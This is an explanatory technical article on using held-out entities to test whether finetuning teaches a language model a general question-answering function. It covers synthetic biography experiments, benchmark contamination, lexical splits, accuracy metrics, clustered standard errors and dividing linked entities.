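# Testing whether finetuning teaches a general function by holding out entities

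## Why correct answers do not show what finetuning taught

Holding out entities is a way to test what finetuning has taught a language model. An entity is the person, place or thing a fact is about, and an attribute is a property of it, such as birth city. The model first reads facts about many entities in ordinary text. Its developer then finetunes it on questions and answers about some of those entities (the training entities) and tests it on questions about the others (the held-out entities). Correct answers about held-out entities are evidence that finetuning taught the model something more general than the specific answers in the finetuning data.

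A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true continuations in a very large body of text more probable. Finetuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers can train a model to answer questions by finetuning it on pairs of questions and answers.

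Full finetuning updates every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small correction to them, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. Most parameters are in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. For a pretrained matrix W with m rows and n columns, the adapted model uses W + (α/r)AB, where A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. The developer chooses a rank r far below m and n, so A and B contain far fewer numbers than W. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

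LoRA's small correction matches full finetuning in some cases but not in others. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites one experiment in which LoRA matched or beat full finetuning on GPT-3 with 10,000 times fewer trained parameters, and another in which LoRA with ranks of 16 and 64 did worse than full finetuning on the smaller Llama-2-7B. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews work that found that LoRA also leaves a model closer to its pretrained knowledge, while full finetuning fits the new examples more tightly. A failure on held-out entities after LoRA could therefore just mean that the correction was too small. To guard against this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) also run full finetuning wherever they report a negative result in *Physics of Language Models*.

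### One answer, two possible origins

Suppose a user asks a model which city Abraham Lincoln was born in, and it answers Hodgenville, Kentucky. Perhaps the pretraining text contained a biography of Lincoln, and the model extracted the birthplace from what it had stored. But the model would give the same answer if the text also contained the question, perhaps on a quiz site, and the model reproduced the answer that followed it.

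Allen-Zhu and Li, who give this example, add that the biography alone may not be enough for a model to answer the question. A model can memorise the sentence about Hodgenville well enough to complete it perfectly from its opening words, and still fail to give the same fact as the answer to a question. So even if the biography was in the data and the model is good at memorising, the answer did not necessarily come from the biography.

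An obvious test is to delete the question from the data, retrain the model and check whether it still gives the answer, but it is hard to decide what counts as the question. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a filter could miss a question about the city where Lincoln grew up, a more complicated version in French, or a version in broken English. Any of these might teach the model the answer.

Experiments on benchmark contamination show that training on reworded test questions can greatly raise a model's score. Developers usually look for test questions in their training data by matching strings. The check for GPT-3 looked for a shared run of 13 words, and the check for GPT-4 looked for one of 50 characters. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions until such a filter no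 longer caught them. Training Llama 2 13B on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, raised its score from 54.8 to 85.9 percent. Training it on a Chinese translation of the exam raised the score to 80.9 percent. The retrained models reached these scores with no worked examples in the prompt, whereas the original model had five.

Published filters still miss most reworded copies of test problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that match a test problem in content but not in wording. They covered all of the finetuning data and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems from the programming contest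 site CodeForces. No single published filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. All the filters together removed about 11 percent for CodeForces and under 1 percent for MBPP. These figures may not apply to questions about birthplaces, but a short factual question can be reworded in at least as many ways as a coding exercise.

A language model can serve as a stricter filter by judging whether two items ask for the same thing, and both groups used one. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used still missed 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs that their own annotators had marked as partial duplicates. A stricter filter can also remove text that should stay. Here it has to remove everything that works as a question about Lincoln's birthplace and keep everything that merely states the birthplace, but a row in a table of presidents, under the heading "Birthplace", arguably does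 both.

It is easier to leave the data about Lincoln alone and ask about somebody else. A memorised answer is one the model gives because its training included that question or an equivalent one. A general function is a procedure that takes any entity the model knows and returns the requested attribute, or something computed from it. Memorised answers behave like a table T, with one entry for each question in the finetuning data. A general function f behaves like a rule:

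- for a training entity e, T(e, birth city) and f(e, birth city) are the same city;
- for a held-out entity e, T has no entry, while f still returns the city.

Both hypotheses therefore predict perfect scores on the training entities, so more questions about those entities cannot distinguish them. The hypotheses make different predictions for held-out entities. A model with only the table T drops to the accuracy it can get by guessing from names and common answers, while a model with f keeps answering correctly if pretraining stored the fact. A model may also have both, using T for the training entities and f for the rest. T does not contribute to its score on held-out entities, so that score still tests for f.

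### Dividing the data by word

Computational linguists met this ambiguity earlier, in much simpler systems built to decide whether X is a kind of Y. A dog is a kind of animal, for example, but a wheel is not a kind of car. The standard approach represented each word by a vector computed from the contexts in which it occurs in a large corpus, and trained a classifier on labelled pairs of these vectors. The classifiers scored well, but Levy and colleagues concluded in 2015 that they had mostly not learned the relation. A classifier trained on (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) can score well by lexical memorisation, which means learning that "animal" is a typical category and accepting any pair that ends in it.

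Levy and colleagues proposed a lexical split, in which no word in the training pairs appears in the test pairs. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, also gave the validation set, which researchers use to tune a system's settings, its own vocabulary. They had noticed that settings that favour memorisation score better when the validation set shares words with the training set. They compared the lexical split with a random split. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the system accepts. HypeNET is their system, a neural network that uses the sentence patterns linking two words.

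| System | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier trained on word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| HypeNET, sentence patterns only | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| HypeNET, patterns and word vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 |
| SLQS, a formula with tuned settings | 0.589 | 0.464 |

Every system scores lower on the lexical split, and the best system drops the most. SLQS, in the last row, compares how general two words are by a fixed formula, so it cannot memorise which words are categories. It still drops more than the trained classifier in the row above, so the two datasets must differ in other respects, and the size of a drop does not measure how much a system memorised. One difference is size. A lexical split has to discard every pair whose words land in different sets, and this one kept 28,295 of 70,679 pairs. Shwartz and colleagues attribute HypeNET's drop to over-generalisation. On the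 lexical split it learned only the broad pattern "X is Y", which also fits a sentence calling chocolate a big problem.

Individual predictions show memorisation more clearly. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how far X is a type of Y, for 2,616 word pairs. They then trained regression models to predict the ratings. People gave (plant, animal) 0.13, but two models trained on the random split gave it 6.95 and 7.39. Both models gave (rib, animal) similarly high scores. On the lexical split, almost all of the simpler regression models did no better than the raw similarity of the two word vectors, which requires no training on the ratings, though here too the training set was smaller.

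Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, applied the idea to named entities, with pairs such as George Washington and president, or Mumbai and city. They split the test data into 83 small portions and, for each portion, removed from the training data only the pairs that shared an entity or a category with it. Their comparison is cleaner because this left about 90 percent of the training data in place. F1 fell by 2 points on the easiest task, which was to tell a correct pair from the same pair reversed. It fell from 0.81 to 0.63 on the hardest task, where the wrong pairs included near misses such as George Washington and astronomer. The smaller training set can hardly account for a drop of that size.

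These experiments have the same basic design as the test for language models. The word vectors come from a corpus that contains all the words, including the test words, much as pretraining covers all the entities. The test words are missing only from the labelled training pairs, as held-out entities are missing only from the finetuning questions. The main difference is that a lexical split keeps both words of a test pair out of the training pairs, whereas holding out entities keeps only the entity out of the finetuning questions, so the same answers can appear in finetuning and testing.

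Shwartz and colleagues argued against making the lexical split the standard. In ordinary use, they said, a system meets new pairs in which at least one word is familiar, and it helps to know that "animal" is often a category. A random split therefore better estimates how a system will perform on new data similar to past data. But it cannot show what the system learned, because memorising and knowing the relation give the same output on familiar words.

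### Overlap in question-answering benchmarks

The same problem turned up, on a larger scale, in the benchmarks of factual questions that researchers used around 2020 to measure how much language models know. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three of them, the best known being Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries with answers from Wikipedia. The benchmarks' makers had split the questions at random, and no test question appeared word for word in training. Yet 63.6 percent of the test answers in Natural Questions also appeared as answers in the training set. Annotators then compared 1,000 of its test questions with training questions that had similar answers, and found a paraphrase with the same answer for 32.5 percent. Most of these paraphrases were near copies, such as "who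 plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The other two benchmarks, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, had similar overlap.

Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems separately on each part of the test set. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. FiD looks up passages in Wikipedia before answering. T5-11B and BART are language models finetuned on the training questions, and they answer from their parameters alone.

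| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training | Only the answer in training | Answer not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying from the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The system in the last row finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer. It only looks up memorised answers, yet it scored slightly higher than BART. A system can therefore get an overall score of 26.5 without learning any general function, and nobody could tell from that score whether it had learned one.

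The right-hand column exaggerates the point somewhat. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be scarcer in that column, so its questions are probably harder as well as new. The column also sorts questions by their answers, whereas the test proposed here depends on whether the entity in the question is new. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) sorts questions by whether that entity is new. On Natural Questions, T5-11B answered 81.5 percent of the questions that overlapped with training correctly, and 12.6 percent of those with an entity absent from the training questions. BART fell from 76.3 to 3.4 percent, while FiD, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia, fell only from 78.9 to 47.7. The paper also reports that 53 percent of T5-11B's answers about new entities were also answers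 in the training data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that they were taken from similar questions. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since well over half of the correct answers in the benchmark also occur in training.

FiD's smaller loss points to a problem that sorting the test questions cannot fix. When T5-11B fails on a new entity, it may lack a general function, or it may have the function but lack the fact because pretraining never stored it. Liu and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Benchmarks built from real questions cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody had checked what the models had read about each entity. An experimenter needs to know that the fact was in the pretraining text to interpret a failure, and that the question was not in it to interpret a success. Allen-Zhu and Li ensured both conditions by inventing 100,000 people and writing everything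 the model would ever read about them.

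## How the entities are divided and the answers scored

Allen-Zhu and Li began with a list of 100,000 people who do not exist. For each person, a program drew a first, a middle and a last name from pools of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names, and drew again if somebody on the list already had that full name. It then drew five attributes, each independently of the others and with every value equally likely:

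- a birth date, with a year from 1900 to 2099, one of 12 months and a day from 1 to 28 (67,200 possible dates);
- one of 200 birth cities in the United States;
- one of 300 American universities;
- one of 100 majors;
- one of 263 employers.

The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Otherwise the attributes are independent, so knowing that someone studied at MIT does not help a model guess their major.

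Allen-Zhu and Li turned the profiles into two sets of biographies. In bioS, a program writes six sentences about each person, one per attribute, and picks each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first sentence, while the other five use a pronoun. In bioR, the language model Llama writes a biography of about 50 words from the same profile, and generation is repeated until all six values appear. These biographies are more varied but less exact. In two of the three samples printed in the paper, the work city from the profile appears only as the place where the person lives.

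### Two people, two stages of training

Pretraining starts from random parameters, so the biographies are the model's only source of facts and of English. The training program joins randomly chosen biographies into sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds the model 96 sequences per step. An average biography has only about 73 tokens, so the model is trained on each one hundreds of times.

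| Biographies | Parameters | Pretraining steps | Readings of each biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| bioS | 124 million | 80,000 | about 540 |
| bioR | 302 million | 150,000 | about 1,000 |
| Either set, to check a negative result | 682 million | 200,000 | about 1,350 |

These models use GPT-2's architecture with a newer method of encoding word positions. Models of the same size with Llama's architecture gave similar results. By the end of pretraining, the models correctly predict well over 99 percent of the tokens that express attributes.

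Finetuning then uses six questions about each person in one half of the list, which makes 300,000 question-answer pairs. It runs for 50,000 steps with 48 sequences per step. No biographies or questions about people in the other half appear at this stage. The model has to learn what the questions mean because its pretraining on bioS included none. Without finetuning, it could fail the test even if it had stored every fact perfectly.

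Suppose Anya Briar Forger is in the training half and Carlos Jameson Stokes is in the held-out half. Both are among Allen-Zhu and Li's sample profiles. Anya was born in Princeton and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Carlos was born in San Francisco and works for United Airlines Holdings in Chicago. The pretraining data includes both biographies about equally often. The finetuning data includes the question "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" followed by "Princeton, NJ", and her other five questions with their answers, but nothing about Carlos.

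Both people then get the same six questions. The model can answer Anya's from the finetuning data alone. For Carlos's birth city, it has to produce "San Francisco, CA". The 50,000 training people share 200 birth cities, so about 250 of them were born in San Francisco. The model has therefore seen that answer during finetuning, but never after a question with Carlos's name. Only his biography connects him to San Francisco, and the sentence that does so refers to him as "he" and does not contain the words "birth city". Birth dates are harder in one respect, because the model must often give an answer that finetuning never showed it. There are 67,200 possible dates, and about 48 percent of held-out people have one that nobody in the training half has.

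### From answers to a score

Allen-Zhu and Li count an answer as correct only if it matches the stored value exactly. "Princeton" without the state is wrong, and so is a synonym. The model generates an answer by extending its four most probable partial answers in parallel and returning the best one. It uses no random sampling, so it gives the same answer every time.

Exact matching tests the form of an answer as well as the fact. This matters little in bioS, where each value is written the same way in the biographies and the answers. In bioR, however, Llama wrote "Baltimore, Maryland" for a profile with "Baltimore, MD", and a model can learn which form the questions require only from the training half. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a more lenient rule, which accepts an answer if the right name occurs anywhere in the 50 tokens the model generates. This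 allows for differences in phrasing, but it would also accept a list of several candidates that included the right one.

To turn the answers into a score, let H be the set of held-out entities and |H| their number. Let c(e, a) be 1 if the model answers correctly about attribute a of entity e, and 0 if it does not. Held-out accuracy for one attribute is then

Acc_H(a) = (1/|H|) × Σ c(e, a), summed over every e in H.

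The average over k attributes is

Acc_H = (1/k) × Σ Acc_H(a), summed over every a.

Training accuracy, Acc_S(a), is the same formula applied to the set S of training entities. The gap between the two is

Gap(a) = Acc_S(a) − Acc_H(a).

Results should include the score for each attribute as well as the average, which can hide large differences. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's runs, the average was 9.7 percent, but the model scored 33 percent on birth dates and an average of about 5 percent on the other five attributes.

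The gap between training and held-out accuracy is most useful when training accuracy is below 100 percent. If the model has memorised every finetuning answer, the gap is just 100 percent minus held-out accuracy, so it adds no information. If both accuracies are 70 percent, the gap of zero shows that the model does as well on new entities as on those it was trained on, and that whatever causes the errors affects both groups.

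The gap between accuracy on training people and accuracy on held-out people has to be measured with the same scoring rule for both groups. In their main charts of finetuning results, Allen-Zhu and Li score held-out people on the whole answer but training people only on its first token, which is easier to get right. For example, many university names in the list begin with "University", so a model can get the first token right and the university wrong. Subtracting the held-out accuracy from the training accuracy in these charts would therefore overstate the gap. Their conclusion does not depend on this, because they separately report that after full finetuning, the model answers almost perfectly about training people but mostly fails on held-out people.

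### Facts that the model can recite

If pretraining was too short to store the facts, held-out accuracy will be low however well finetuning worked. A second version of the score therefore leaves out the facts that the model cannot recite. Give the pretrained model a biography up to the point where a value should appear, and let r(e, a) be 1 if it completes the value correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

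Acc_rec(a) = Σ r(e, a) c(e, a) / Σ r(e, a), with both sums over every e in H.

This is the share of recitable facts about held-out entities that the model can also give as answers to questions.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to memorise 100 invented facts about who wrote what, with a meaningless symbol in place of the verb, and then finetuned it on ordinary wording for 50 of them. After three passes through the facts, the model could recite 48 percent of them, and after finetuning it answered 38 percent correctly. After six passes it could recite all of them, and after finetuning it answered 94 percent correctly. If all the correct answers in the first run were about facts the model could recite, it answered about 79 percent of those correctly (38 out of 48), compared with 94 percent in the second run. On that assumption, most of the 56-point difference between the runs comes from what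 the model had stored rather than from what finetuning taught it. The calculation is rough because the recitation rates cover all 100 facts, including those used in finetuning.

The restriction would change little in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, since their models recite nearly everything. It matters more after short pretraining and for real facts, where nobody knows in advance what a model has stored.

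The recitation test should come before finetuning, because it is meant to measure what the model stored in pretraining. Finetuning can overwrite facts, so it is useful to repeat the test afterwards and score only facts that the model can recite both times. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *MemToC*, where they finetuned models to keep a correct answer from memory even if a software tool returned a wrong one. Finetuning also changed which answers the models knew from memory, so the researchers compared each finetuned model with its original only on questions that fell into the same category for both. Allen-Zhu and Li give another reason to doubt that forgetting explains their failures. LoRA leaves the pretrained parameters in place, and it raised held-out accuracy only slightly.

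Measuring recitation separately on held-out entities is also safer. In mixed training, where the model reads questions and biographies together, it learns to recite the biographies of people in the training group earlier than those of held-out people. An average over both groups would make the held-out facts look better stored than they are.

Even so, recitation is a lenient test. In bioS the name appears only at the start, so the prompt for a late attribute has to include the earlier ones. The prompt for Carlos's work city contains "United Airlines Holdings", and all of that company's employees work in Chicago, so the model can complete the sentence correctly without having connected Chicago to Carlos. A fact can therefore count as recitable even though the model cannot recall it from the name, which is all the question provides.

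### What each pattern of results permits

Training accuracy, held-out accuracy and recitation of held-out facts can each be high or low, which makes eight patterns. "High" means close to the maximum, and "low" means close to the score from guessing.

| Recitation | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model has a general function for this attribute and this kind of question. It may have memorised the training answers as well. |
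| High | High | Low | The model memorised the answers and has no general function that reaches the held-out facts. The result does not show whether pretraining or finetuning is at fault. |
| High | Low | Low | Finetuning did not even teach its own examples. It may have been too short or too weak, so the result does not show whether better finetuning would generalise. |
| High | Low | High | A general function should work for training entities too. Check for wrong answers in the finetuning data or a mistake in scoring. |
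| Low | High | High | The model knows the facts from somewhere else. Either questions about held-out entities leaked into training, or the recitation test used wording that the model had not learned. |
| Low | High | Low | The model memorised the training answers but never stored the held-out facts. The result says nothing about a general function. |
| Low | Low | High | The results conflict. Look for leaked questions or an error in the division. |
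| Low | Low | Low | Neither stage of training worked, so the test has not begun. |

Only the first two rows show whether finetuning taught a general function, and both require high recitation and high training accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li found both patterns, depending on how the pretraining text presented the facts. The sixth row is the easiest to misread, because someone who saw only high training accuracy and low held-out accuracy would mistake it for the second row and conclude that finetuning had taught nothing general. T5-11B's failures on new entities in Natural Questions were ambiguous in this way.

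Many real results fall between high and low. A held-out accuracy of 50 percent could mean that the model correctly answers every question about half the entities, or that it correctly answers questions about half the attributes for every entity. The first pattern suggests that pretraining stored some entities better than others, while the second suggests that finetuning taught a function for only some attributes. The average is the same in both cases, so every value of c(e, a) is worth keeping.

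### What "out-of-distribution" means here

Allen-Zhu and Li call held-out accuracy "out-of-distribution" (OOD) accuracy. The term usually describes a test on a different kind of data from the training data, such as testing a classifier on drawings after training it on photographs. By that definition, the held-out half is an ordinary test set from the same distribution as the other half. One program drew all 100,000 people from the same pools, wrote their biographies by the same method and generated the same six questions about each of them. Swapping the two halves should change the results only by chance.

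The label makes more sense if one looks at both stages of training together and sorts the texts by type and by person:

| | Biographies | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training half | In training | In training |
| Held-out half | In training | Only in the test |

Three of the four combinations occur in training, and every test question comes from the fourth. In that sense the test lies outside the training distribution. But the two groups of people differ only in whether training included questions about them.

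A good result therefore supports a prediction about more people from the same population, but it does not show that the model could answer questions about companies, or about people whose biographies follow a different pattern. Testing this requires training and held-out groups that differ in that respect. In one such test, Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five biographies each, finetuned the model on questions about that group, and tested it on the original group, whose members had one biography each. The results hardly changed when they finetuned on questions about half of the original group instead, so the choice of finetuning group mattered little, at least for this difference in the pretraining text.

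### How precise the score is

A different sample of held-out entities would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

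Suppose an experimenter asks one question about each of 50 held-out entities, and the model gets 38 right, or 76 percent. The standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24/50) = 0.060, or about 6 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, or 64 to 88 percent. With 50,000 held-out people, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the standard error for the same score is 0.2 percentage points.

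The formula assumes that answers are independent, but answers about the same entity are not. If the model learned Carlos's biography poorly in pretraining, it will probably miss several of his attributes. Answers to different wordings of one question are even more closely related. Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of 76 percent on facts left out of finetuning, averaged over five relations and ten wordings. With 50 such facts per relation, the average covers 2,500 answers about 250 facts. If all the answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 points. If the ten wordings for each fact always succeeded or failed together, it would be 2.7 points. The true standard error should lie between these two values.

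Miller's solution is to add a term for every pair of answers in the same group, or cluster:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two different answers about the same entity, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If the answers about an entity tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the error grows. With m questions about each entity and an average correlation of ρ between them, the formula reduces to

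SE_clustered = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 50 entities, six questions each and a score of 76 percent, the simple formula treats the 300 answers as independent and gives a standard error of 2.5 points. If answers about the same entity have a correlation of 0.5, the error is 4.6 points. With a correlation of 1 it rises to 6 points, because the five additional questions about each entity add no information. Miller computed both the simple and the clustered error for existing benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.9 times as large as the simple one on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in several languages, and 3 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text.

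An extreme case is the evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026), which has 17,942 rows made by varying nine sentences. Resampling the rows shows how the score would change with more variations of those nine sentences. To learn how it would change with other sentences, one has to resample the sentences. Held-out entities call for the same treatment, and the method is known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw as many entities as there are in H, at random and with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
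2. Keep all the answers about each entity together, and count them as often as the entity came up.
3. Compute the accuracy from these weighted answers.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

*MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of misleading contexts, uses this procedure with 489 clusters. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where his formula is enough. But the bootstrap is convenient for the accuracy on recitable facts, because the number of recitable facts changes with every draw. It accounts for this if the numerator and denominator use the same weights.

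Neither method is reliable with few entities. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and both kinds got worse with smaller samples. The usual formula fails if a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because p(1 − p), and therefore the estimated error, is then zero. This matters here because a model that only memorised its answers may well get every held-out question wrong.

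For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative to the simple interval that still works when scores are near 0 or 100 percent. For 38 correct answers out of 50, it runs from 63 to 86 percent, close to the simple interval. For 0 out of 50, it runs from 0 to 7 percent, so a model that fails on all 50 entities could still have learned a general function that works for one entity in twenty. For several questions per entity, the only method in their simulations with the right coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian model that gives each cluster of questions its own success rate and estimates how widely those rates vary. Resampling by entity is still much better than resampling by question, but with 50 entities it probably gives an interval that is somewhat too narrow.

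Comparisons need standard errors too. The gap between training and held-out accuracy compares two separate groups of entities, so its standard error is √(SE_S² + SE_H²), where SE_S and SE_H are the standard errors of the two accuracies. A comparison of two finetuned models on the same held-out entities is more precise if one first takes the difference between the models for each entity, because this removes the variation that comes from some entities being harder for both.

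All these intervals describe one division and one finetuning run. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016), which tested word classifiers on splits without shared words, reports that results varied considerably when a new random seed produced a different split, and recommends repeating the experiment with several splits. With two halves, the simplest way to do this is to swap them. Varlamov and colleagues trained on each half of their questions and tested on the other, so every question was held out once.

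The last source of error is the choice of settings. Allen-Zhu and Li tried six combinations of settings for full finetuning and reported the best score on held-out people. This strengthens a negative result, since no combination worked, but luck can inflate a positive one. They chose the better of two LoRA ranks in the same way, though with 50,000 held-out people the effect of luck is negligible. With 50 held-out entities and a standard error of 6 points, choosing the better of two equally good settings could add about 3 points. Choosing the settings on a separate third group of entities avoids this, similar to how the validation set of Shwartz and colleagues had its own vocabulary.

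### Entities that are linked to each other

No biography in bioS mentions anyone else on the list, so the people can be divided in any way. But real facts often connect entities, and invented ones can too. In Wu and colleagues' invented facts, Cody Ross is the mother of Gene Finley. If Gene is a training entity and Cody is held out, finetuning includes the question of who Gene's mother is, and the test might ask who Cody's child is. In that case the model has effectively seen the answer in finetuning, so a correct reply no longer shows that it used the pretraining text.

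A connection between two entities is a problem if a training answer about one states or implies the answer to a test question about the other. Thousands of people in bioS share a birth city or an employer with somebody in the other half, so no division would be possible if every shared value counted as a problem.

One can picture the entities as points, with a line for each fact that links two of them. A division sorts the points into two sets. Facts with both ends in the same set can stay. Facts that cross from one set to the other have to go, since they would connect training to testing. If each entity goes into the test set with probability q, independently of the rest, then on average

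- (1 − q)² of the facts remain for training,
- q² remain for testing,
- 2q(1 − q) cross over, and the experimenter has to discard them.

An equal division therefore loses half the data. If q is one quarter, there are nine training facts for each test fact, and the loss is 37.5 percent. The word-pair datasets roughly fit this calculation. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) reports that an earlier equal split discarded around half of the pairs, while a split of about 90 to 10 discarded around 30 percent.

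Graph partitioning reduces the number of pairs lost by choosing sets with few lines between them. The Kernighan–Lin algorithm starts with any two sets and exchanges points between them to reduce the number of lines that cross, stopping when further exchanges no longer help. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used it for pairs such as bee and insect, treating each word as a point and each pair as a line. This produced 2,676 training pairs and 419 test pairs, with no word appearing in both sets. Another split of the same dataset in the paper has 4,018 pairs, which implies that partitioning dropped about 923 pairs, or 23 percent. Assigning words at random, with the same ratio of training to test pairs, would lose about 41 percent.

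The algorithm also tends to group related things, because it looks for sets with few lines between them. Tools may end up on one side and animals on the other. The two groups then differ in kind as well as in exposure to questions, which brings the test closer to the usual meaning of out-of-distribution but may also make it easier or harder for reasons unrelated to finetuning. The best check is to test the model on each split before finetuning as well, as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

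Their method finetunes a model so that the probability it gives "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of" agrees with how strongly it favours "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. The scores below are correlations between these two judgements for Gemma-2-2B, multiplied by 100. For the split in the middle row, the researchers held out 10 of the 44 categories, such as vehicles and musical instruments, for the test.

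| Split | Before finetuning | After finetuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.4 | 94.2 | 17.8 |
| No shared categories | 81.8 | 92.3 | 10.5 |
| No shared words (Kernighan–Lin) | 75.9 | 93.3 | 17.4 |

The scores after finetuning are within 2 points of each other, but the gains differ by more than that. Finetuning added much less on the split without shared categories, but that test set is easier, so the model started with a higher score and had less room to improve. On the split without any shared words, finetuning helped almost as much as on the random split, though the test sets were still not equivalent. On incorrect pairs alone, the model scored 45.1 before finetuning with the random split and 32.5 with the Kernighan–Lin split.

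*Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* proves that finding the best possible division is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. The paper's program, which splits biological datasets, approximates the best division by grouping similar items first and then assigning whole groups to the training or test set.

If the links form many small, separate groups, no facts have to be removed. Varlamov and colleagues used questions that come in chains, where the answer to one question is the subject of the next. They divided 575 questions into halves of 287 and 288, keeping each chain and each group of related questions in the same half. This does not work if a few entities have links to almost everything, as "animal" does in a list of word pairs, because all the entities then belong to one group.

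With such a hub, one can divide the data many times instead of once. *Relations such as Hypernymy* describes sorting words into 20 portions and testing on one portion at a time, removing from training only the pairs that share a word with that portion. Gupta and colleagues used a similar method. With the 20 portions, every pair is tested exactly once, although the size of the training set varies widely between portions. A language model would need 20 finetuning runs, but all of them can start from the same pretrained model.

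Links between entities also affect the standard error. If the model's answers about linked entities tend to be right or wrong together, whole linked groups should be resampled instead of single entities. There are fewer groups than entities, so the confidence interval becomes wider. *KinyaMed* accepts this loss of independent units in order to guarantee against leakage.

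## Which rival explanations the division excludes

A model that correctly answers questions about held-out entities cannot have copied the answers from finetuning questions about those entities, because there were none. But it could still have answered correctly without using what it read about the entities in pretraining. It may have seen the same questions before finetuning, guessed from common answers or the entity's name, or inferred one attribute from another. The experimenter may also have accidentally included facts about held-out entities in the finetuning data, or chosen the settings that happened to score best on those entities. Dividing the entities does little to rule out most of these explanations, so each needs its own control.

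### Questions the model has already seen

The division applies only to the finetuning data. If the pretraining text contains a question about Carlos's birth city, putting Carlos in the held-out group does not remove it, and the model may answer correctly because it was already trained on that question. Allen-Zhu and Li can exclude this explanation because they controlled all of their models' training data. No one can exclude it for a model pretrained on web text, because filters easily miss reworded questions.

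A partial substitute is to use facts that an existing model is unlikely to know, and to test the model before teaching it those facts. *ContinuousBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much models learn from synthetic text, does this for two collections of text. Without training on the first collection, models with 1 and 4 billion parameters answered 1.0 and 1.1 percent of the questions about it correctly. After training, they answered 88.2 and 96.4 percent correctly. On the second collection, which contains news, the smaller model went from 9.6 to 51.3 percent and the larger one from 14.1 to 70.4 percent. Earlier exposure can explain almost none of the first result. On the news questions, the larger model's initial 14.1 percent does not show whether it knew those facts or guessed them.

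### Common answers

In bioS, 13.7 percent of the 263 employers have their headquarters in New York, so a model that answers "New York, NY" to every question about work cities will score about 13.7 percent without using any information about the people. Holding out people does not prevent this, because the model can learn from the finetuning answers that New York is common, and it is just as common in the held-out half.

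A simple correction estimates how much of a score is knowledge. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, and that its guesses are right with probability B. Its accuracy is then A = k + (1 − k)B, which gives

k = (A − B)/(1 − B).

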